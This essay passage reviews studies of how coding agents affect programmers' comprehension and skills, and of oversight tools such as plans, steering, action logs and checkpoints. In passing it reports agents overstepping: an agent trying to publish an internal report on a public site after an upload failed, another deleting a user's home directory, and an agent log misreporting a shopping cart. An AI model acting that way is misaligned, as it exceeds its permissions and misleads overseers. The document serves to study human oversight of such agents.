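*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what people know about a program after an agent has helped them build it. In the study, 54 computer science students made a web version of tic-tac-toe with modified rules and a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could explain syntax and give short generic snippets but couldn't see their code, so they had to write or adapt all the code themselves. The students had 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow.

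The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code, which a language model had tailored to each program:

| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
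| What would happen if this code changed in a certain way? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own programs. That result partly reflects memory, which an engineer with the file open doesn't need. The question about a piece of code's purpose is better evidence that they understood less. The groups did equally well on the last question, which comes closest to what a repair requires, but Balepur and colleagues suspect it was too easy.

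In the final task, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their game by adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent group's lead shrank to an estimated 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. A statistical model splits this small difference into two larger, opposing effects. It estimates that starting from better code helped the agent users by about 18 points, while understanding that code less set them back by about 20.

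That split is less certain than the test scores, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but not the level of understanding. The chatbot users had also practised with the chatbot throughout the first task, while the agent users got only a five-minute warm-up. The participants were students working on a small game with GPT-4.1, now an old model. A better agent would provide better starting code, which could give agent users the advantage or give them even less reason to read the code.

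The students' ratings of how well they understood their code rose and fell with their scores, whereas confidence was almost useless for detecting the silent defects in finished code. A team can therefore ask an engineer whether she understands a program, and if she says she doesn't, she is probably right. Most of the agent users still preferred the agent. One participant rarely reviewed its edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

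### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a different loss, the knowledge an engineer would take to her next project. In a randomised trial within a programme run by Anthropic, 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but had been told to finish the tasks as fast as possible.

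According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had programmed for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

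The gap was widest on debugging questions, which matter most for taking over. Shen and Tamkin offer the plausible explanation that the median participant without AI ran into three errors, while the median AI user ran into only one. Some of those errors forced people to learn how Trio works before they could continue.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

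| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to the assistant | 4 | 22 | 35% |
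| Repeatedly had the assistant debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven participants who asked only about concepts did about as well as people without AI, but they also did the programming themselves. Only five participants let the assistant write code and still scored well, which is weak evidence that delegating and then asking questions preserves learning. The participants chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions may have been quicker learners anyway. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

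Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern among their agent users, with one exception. Students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those whose next prompt accepted the edits automatically. Students who translated the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who copied them into the prompt. But the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of any prompting group. They may have asked because they were already lost, and "explain the whole project" is a much vaguer request than a question about one function. Together, the studies suggest that it helps to work out part of the answer before or after the agent produces it, but they don't show that explanations help a reader who does nothing with them.

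Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their trial did, because agents require less participation. That seems likely, but the trial lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterward, so it can't show how a year of working with agents affects an engineer who already knows the field.

### Evidence that AI can build skill

Developers who use these tools at work often report learning from them. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work they could not do before. They also reported learning new skills with AI. The survey did not test what they could do without AI, so they may be able to do some of this new work only with the tool.

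*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses behavioural data rather than self-reports. It tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025, and checks who qualified for two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with some people letting AI replace their practice and others using it to practise better. The competitions tend to admit the second group. The study is observational and covers unusually ambitious people, but it suggests that a manager can't tell the two groups apart by their AI-assisted work, which may look the same. Similarly, in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, background knowledge predicted how well people did the first task with the chatbot but not with the agent.

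The largest study suggests that expertise in the task is more valuable than coding skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read the transcripts of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The model rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which reconciliation rules a script had to enforce.

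A session counted as a strict success only if the model judged that the user had achieved the goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts succeeded 15% of the time and novices 4%. The comparison adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, among other factors. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

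These results support the view that an agent's user needs to understand the problem more than the programming language. But the study would count a login fix as a success if its tests passed, even if the fix kept sessions open for a year. The model also rated expertise and success from the same transcripts. It based expertise partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. And every user had the agent available throughout, so the study didn't test whether they could take over from it.

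The Claude Code findings about experts can be right and still be consistent with the experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data mostly record people using skills they already have, while experiments can measure how new skills form, but only on a small scale. For example, an accountant who catches a faulty reconciliation rule learned the rules before she had an agent, and the Claude Code data can't show how her successor will learn them.

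### A healthcare platform its operator couldn't read

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an operator who controlled a program but was not able to take over its code. She had no formal training in software engineering and used Claude Code to build and run a platform that supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

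She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. After the agent wrote the code, the change went through tests and a review by a second agent that hadn't seen the development conversation. She then tried it herself in a private staging copy. Nothing reached production without her approval, and the agents had no access to production data. She also decided which lessons to add to the rulebook that the agent read at the start of every session.

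Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she had control at the points where the agents' work became permanent or could affect the practice. She set the task, limited the agents' access and could refuse a release. She could also judge visible results, such as whether an appointment appeared on the right day, as well as a programmer could, and perhaps better.

Her checks failed where she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a working backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 2 of 10 checks didn't start and the other 8 passed, it would show 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it,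 which disrupted the platform. Sometimes nobody noticed when the monitoring failed, which is the problem Bainbridge had raised by asking who notices when the alarm system isn't working.

The operator learned from these failures. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had specific faults recreated to confirm that the matching tests failed. This method requires a clear idea of what should go wrong, but no programming knowledge. The researchers compared her checks with 84 items from public security standards and US health-privacy rules and found that the checks covered 69.

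That leaves 15 items uncovered, and covering one doesn't prove the platform is secure against it. The study didn't assess legal compliance or count defects. Only agents from the same model family as the code's author read all of it, and they may miss the same problems. The operator helped design the system she described, so she may have judged it too favorably. One case also can't show how often such an arrangement works.

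### When the agent is down or wrong

The healthcare operator's method implies that a person can control code without understanding it if she can specify what it should do, verify that it does so, and return to an earlier version if it doesn't. An outage tests whether she can do all three.

Suppose the web application stops accepting logins on a Monday morning, and the agent's provider is offline too. If Friday's release caused the failure, restoring the previous version lets customers back in, and whoever does it doesn't need to read any code. Bainbridge makes the same exception for industrial plants, which can just shut down when doing so is simple and cheap.

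But the fault may not come from a release. If an outside service that the login page depends on has changed, every stored version fails. If a bug has been writing wrong expiry dates to the database for a month, restoring the code leaves the dates wrong. Checking the login page against the specification and tests would only confirm the failure that customers have already reported. The healthcare operator would need someone else to find the cause.

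A team can get some protection against an outage by buying access to a second company's agent. A second agent helps less when the first is available but wrong. A person who can't read the code can test each proposed repair in staging and reject it if it fails, but she can't tell the agent much about where to look next. The participants who kept asking the assistant to debug their Trio code were the slowest and learned the least. Someone who can't read the code can still help if she knows the business, for example by noticing that only customers with two accounts are affected.

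A rough calculation shows when knowing the code is worth its cost. Let *r* be the share of failures that a rollback fixes. The average length of an outage is then

*r* × (rollback time) + (1 − *r*) × (repair time)

In an invented example, a rollback takes 10 minutes and fixes 80% of failures. An engineer who knows the code repairs each of the others in one hour, while one who has to learn it first takes five. The average outage lasts 20 minutes with the first engineer and 68 with the second, entirely because of the one failure in five that a rollback can't fix. If rollbacks fixed 95% of failures, the averages would be 12.5 and 24.5 minutes.

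It can be enough for engineers to specify, verify and roll back changes if the results are visible, the changes are reversible and the service can stop while someone finds help. If a payroll report can wait until tomorrow, spending five hours reading the code to fix it may be acceptable, and paying someone to stay familiar with that code would be a waste. Otherwise, at least one person who can be reached in time has to understand the code, though this needn't be the person who directs the agent. If a system that accepts payments or shows a nurse the current medication took five hours to repair, the delay could do serious harm, even if such failures were rare.

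That person needs practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator. She also observed that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene. A software team can arrange this practice more easily, since a staging copy of its system is already a fairly good simulator. The team could switch the agent off for an afternoon, plant a fault in the session code and ask an engineer to find it. None of these studies shows how often an engineer would need this practice to stay competent, but the team could at least replace the invented one hour and five hours with times measured on its own code.

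## Plans, live steering, logs and undo

An engineer who understands the session code can correct the agent only if the tool shows her something she can judge and gives her time to respond. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing its output afterwards. The developers talked most about review and rarely monitored agents live.

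The four kinds partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and the agents' tasks were fairly small. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what these people do than of how common it is.

### Before the run

Some interviewees worked hard to limit the agent, listing files it must never delete or maintaining an instruction file for each project. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control either way. Their feeling was reasonable, because an agent can ignore an instruction file much more easily than it can bypass a sandbox.

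Many tools support joint planning with a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and proposes steps but changes nothing until the user accepts them. For the login bug, the plan might be to store expiry times in UTC, let sessions last 30 minutes and update the "remember me" test. The engineer can see that the second step is a decision that affects her customers, which she could easily miss in the finished diff, where it would be one number among all the changed lines.

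If the plan is editable, she can change the 30 herself. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype with editable plans for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The prototype asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows a list of steps that the user can rewrite, and starts only when the user accepts the list.

Experienced developers also limit how much of a plan the agent carries out at once. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. Eleven of the 13 wrote a plan or revised one the agent had drafted, and the other two were only debugging. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let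 the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median participant gave the agent 1.8 steps per prompt.

"Vibing" here means trusting the agent's code without careful review, and the paper's title slightly overstates how far these developers avoided it. Three of the 13, all working outside their own field, didn't necessarily review the code, though they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so the respondents were probably keener on agents than most developers. People may also plan more carefully while a researcher is watching. The study shows how developers exercised control but not how many errors they caught that way.

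### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. One likely reason is that an engineer can judge a plan largely from what she already knows, such as how long customers should stay logged in. The plan also arrives while she is still thinking about the task, and approving a bad one would leave her with a long wait followed by a long review.

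But the gap doesn't show that users examine plans thirteen times as carefully, because a plan bundles many decisions. Suppose users objected to 3% of individual decisions and a plan contained 16 independent ones. They would then reject

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans without paying any more attention to each decision. Real decisions aren't independent and plans vary in length, so this only illustrates how large the effect of bundling could be.

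Users may also reject a plan because they prefer something else, such as a different library, or to ask for a revision. Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons or report how many bad plans users accepted. To measure how often users accept bad plans, someone would have to plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands.

An experiment outside programming suggests that people would miss some of these steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people use agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. The agents could work well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out, but plans that only seemed plausible easily led users to misplace their trust.

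Once a developer has accepted a plan, they may also treat it as a record of what the agent did. Several developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the plan when they reviewed finished work. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. But an agent can follow the step "reset the test data" and still connect to the wrong database, which the plan would not show.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) compared an editable plan with an ordinary chat window that used the same agent. Sixteen researchers tried both on literature searches and similar tasks from their own projects. With the editable plan, they could assign a step to themselves or the agent, correct its output and run it again. They edited 28 of 86 steps. They found the agent easier to steer with the plan than in the chat (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5), but ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly.

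Participants spent about 34% of the session inspecting output when they used the editable plan, compared with 54% when they used the chat. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from passive reading to active engagement. The drop could also mean that people had less opportunity to notice mistakes, and the study didn't count how many they caught.

### During the run

While the agent is working, the engineer can interrupt it, which prevents further steps but doesn't reverse completed ones. She can also send a steering message, such as "leave the tests alone", which the model receives before a later step. A progress display shows her which step the agent has reached. With a hard stop, the software halts the agent at a point chosen in advance, such as before its first database command. This works whatever the model outputs, even if she isn't watching.

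In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But most developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues never actively looked at the agent's reasoning, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. These findings may be compatible, since "watching" can mean an occasional glance and small tasks leave little to watch.

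Wu and colleagues also asked why people intervened. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rare, or they may finish before anyone can react, like the one that deleted the Mac user's home directory.

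Steering messages don't always work. One interviewee told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This may happen because the failed attempts remain in the model's context. The interviews date from mid-2025, and newer models may well respond better.

Interrupting an agent at the right moment could avoid much of this. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should stop at meaningful "control points", where users can redirect the work before it is finished. It adds that nobody has a principled method for choosing these points. *PAUSE* (2026) tests one candidate, when the agent first asks to edit source code. By then the agent has usually read the relevant files but hasn't changed any. In the login example, the engineer could learn at this point that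 the agent attributes the problem to the clock.

PAUSE stops the agent once, at that moment, and gives it a repair plan. Across 800 programming tasks from two benchmarks, the agent solved more tasks and processed less text with this intervention. However, the plan came from a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably accounts for part of the gain. A person would take longer and might not have a better plan, so the result is stronger evidence for intervening at that moment than for human steering.

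Mozannar and colleagues also used a model in place of a person. Their agent correctly answered 30.3% of 162 general questions that required web searches, files or code. When a simulated user with extra information about each task commented on the plan and helped on request, the figure rose to 51.9%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, which suggests that a little human input could improve results substantially. But in 18% of tasks the agent relied on the simulated user for the final answer, so some of the gain came from the simulated user doing the agent's work. The simulated user was also always attentive and available, which a real user may not be.

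Users seem to want answers to particular questions. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a display of a coding agent's steps and found that participants didn't follow the whole record. One valued being able to "ask about the current state more clearly, without having to stop it". Asking disrupts the work less than stopping the agent, but the answer may be wrong if the model bases it on its own account of the work. The software can more reliably report which command is running and which files have changed.

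### Several agents at once

Engineers who don't watch a run often start another one. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 31 of 99 developers described using several agents, most often to work on tasks in parallel. This divides their attention. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs a decision. If an engineer visits *n* agents in turn and wants none of them to wait, each visit can last at most

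10 / (*n* − 1) minutes

because she has to deal with all the others before the first one stops again. Some of that time goes on remembering what the agent was doing. If this takes one minute, she has the following time left to judge the work:

| Agents | Longest visit | Time left for judging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 min | 9 min |
| 3 | 5 min | 4 min |
| 5 | 2 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| 8 | 1 min 26 s | 26 s |
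| 11 | 1 min | none |

These inputs are invented, and real agents don't stop at regular intervals. But an engineer with eight agents has to either let some of them wait or make decisions in seconds. Letting them wait is usually safer, since an idle agent does no damage. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

Magentic-UI lists parallel sessions and puts a red dot beside any that needs the user's input. This works when the software detects that it needs help, but it does not flag a session in which the agent has made a wrong assumption without detecting it.

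That happened in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm each used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. People and agents together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants spotted this, one of them only because they happened to be watching at the right time.

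The participants had a plan editor, a live view, a pause button and approval prompts. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many more errors they would have missed without these features, or how many fewer if they had run one task at a time. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier reported a usability score of 74.6 out of 100 for what appear to be the same sessions, but they gave no count of errors, and a favourable usability score doesn't mean that people are catching mistakes.

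### After the run: diffs and logs

A grouped diff sorts changes by purpose instead of by file, as an ordinary diff does. The login repair might appear as "expiry time", "remember me" and "other changes", and the last group would immediately show the engineer that the agent had done something she didn't request. But if the agent writes the labels, it may put a risky edit under a harmless one, so the engineer still needs easy access to the full diff.

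Diffs could also save engineers from reviewing the same code twice. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to check everything again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A diff against the last version the engineer reviewed would show only what had changed since.

An action log records each tool call with its time, its result and who or what approved it. It can reveal actions that a code review would miss, yet only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agent actions. The log also has to be accurate. In another Magentic-UI task, a participant ordering a pizza with side dishes believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to the cart when the cart contained only two. A coding agent's log should therefore take its results from the database or server that the agent changed.

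Since few people read a full log, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary. Twelve people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 min |
| Written justification with links to evidence | 52% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist of requirements and list of assumptions | 65% | 8.7 min |

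Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible sequence of steps can still include one that the agent carried out badly.

The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved (0.18), and they were more confident when they missed an error (0.85). With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Designers should still take the rise in confidence seriously, because a clearer display can make people more sure of a wrong answer.

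All three studies used an agent that browsed the web. A list of assumptions might work well for code, since an entry such as "assumed that sessions should last a year" would immediately expose the login defect. But the list can only include assumptions that the agent identifies as assumptions.

Comparable tests with coding agents are scarce. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) randomly assigned 16 developers to supervise a coding agent with or without a graph view of the project. A randomized comparison is the right kind of test, but with eight people per group, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. No controlled study appears to have measured whether plan approval, grouped diffs, action logs or checkpoints help engineers catch more of a coding agent's errors.

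### What a checkpoint can restore

A checkpoint is a saved state of the files or the session that an engineer can restore. It lets the engineer try something risky and discard the result. Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted reversibility, among other things, before granting more autonomy. Some developers in Huang and colleagues' study already used version control to undo an agent's work.

But restoring files reverses only what happened to those files:

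| What the agent did | Effect of restoring the files | What else the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited source code | Reverses the edit | Nothing, if the code has gone no further |
| Changed or deleted database rows | None | A backup or a record of the old values |
| Sent a message | None | A correction, which may arrive too late |
| Deployed a new version of a service | None on the running service | A new deployment of the old version, and repairs to anything the new one did |
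| Exposed a password | Removes it from the current files | A new password, and a check on who used the old one |

At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had gone through, someone could have deleted the page, but not any copies other people had made.

Even for files, the engineer has to know what the checkpoint covers. If it records only changes made with the agent's editing tool, it will miss a file that a shell command deleted. Similarly, version control can't restore work that nobody saved to it.

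In both Cocoa and the Magentic-UI sessions, users valued or asked for a way to return to an earlier step and continue from there. With code, restoring the files from that step can cause a new fault. If the agent has since changed the database, the old program will run against the changed database, a combination that nobody has tested.

### A schema change from request to rollback

A schema is the structure of a database, including its tables and columns. Suppose the web application stores customers' telephone numbers in two columns, `phone` and `mobile`, and the engineer asks the agent to replace them with a single column. The agent drafts this change:

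```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone_number text;
UPDATE customers SET phone_number = COALESCE(mobile, phone);
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN mobile;
```

The second line copies the mobile number, or the other number if there is no mobile number. The last two lines delete the old columns. In this invented example, 1,140 of the company's 48,000 customers have a different number in each column, so the change would destroy one number for each of them. The tests wouldn't reveal this if every test customer had only one number.

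The engineer has seven opportunities to catch this or a related fault:

| Decision point | What the screen should show | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Every database the agent can log in to | Access to production |
| Approving the plan | Steps that delete data, assumptions, and how many customers have two numbers | The loss of 1,140 numbers |
| Hard stop before the first database command | The database's name, the exact commands and the time of the last snapshot | A wrong database, or commands that depart from the plan |
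| Watching the rehearsal | The current step, and what state the database would be in if she stopped now | A half-finished change |
| Reviewing the result | Grouped changes, with counts from the database before and after | Missing numbers, or code that still uses an old column |
| Releasing to production | The latest backup that someone has successfully restored | A backup that doesn't work |
| Deleting the old columns | Which programs still read them, and which numbers have changed since the release | A program that breaks, or the loss of the way back |

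Saving the 1,140 numbers takes the least work at plan approval, but the agent can't supply the count because it has no access to production. The engineer gets it herself with a read-only query. She then tells the agent to copy each customer's second number into that customer's notes and to leave the old columns in place. She will delete the columns in a separate release a month later.

At the hard stop, she compares the commands with the plan and lets them run on a disposable copy of the test database. If she interrupts them, some databases can cancel the whole change as one unit, while others apply certain steps immediately and would leave the table half changed. A stop button should show which of these will happen.

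When the rehearsal ends, the counts show that no numbers are missing. She also has the agent undo the change on the copy and checks that the table matches its original state. A reminder service in another repository still reads `mobile`, but the diff can't show her that. To find it, she needs the database's record of which programs use the column.

She releases the change on Tuesday, together with a new version of the reminder service. On Thursday customers complain that they have stopped getting text reminders. The service now reads `phone_number`, which contains a landline number for some of them. The old columns still exist, so she can restore the previous versions of both programs within minutes.

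But 85 customers have changed their numbers since Tuesday, and the application saved the changes only in the new column. If she restored only the programs, the application would go back to using these customers' old numbers. The rollback screen should list the affected customers before she confirms. She can't copy the new numbers back automatically because the new column doesn't record which are mobiles, so someone has to sort them by hand.

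The agent's original script would have deleted the old columns on Tuesday. Restoring Monday night's backup over the live database would have recovered them but erased every order placed since then, so she would have had to load the backup into a separate database, extract the two columns and merge them with the current records. Meanwhile, customers would have continued to miss their reminders.
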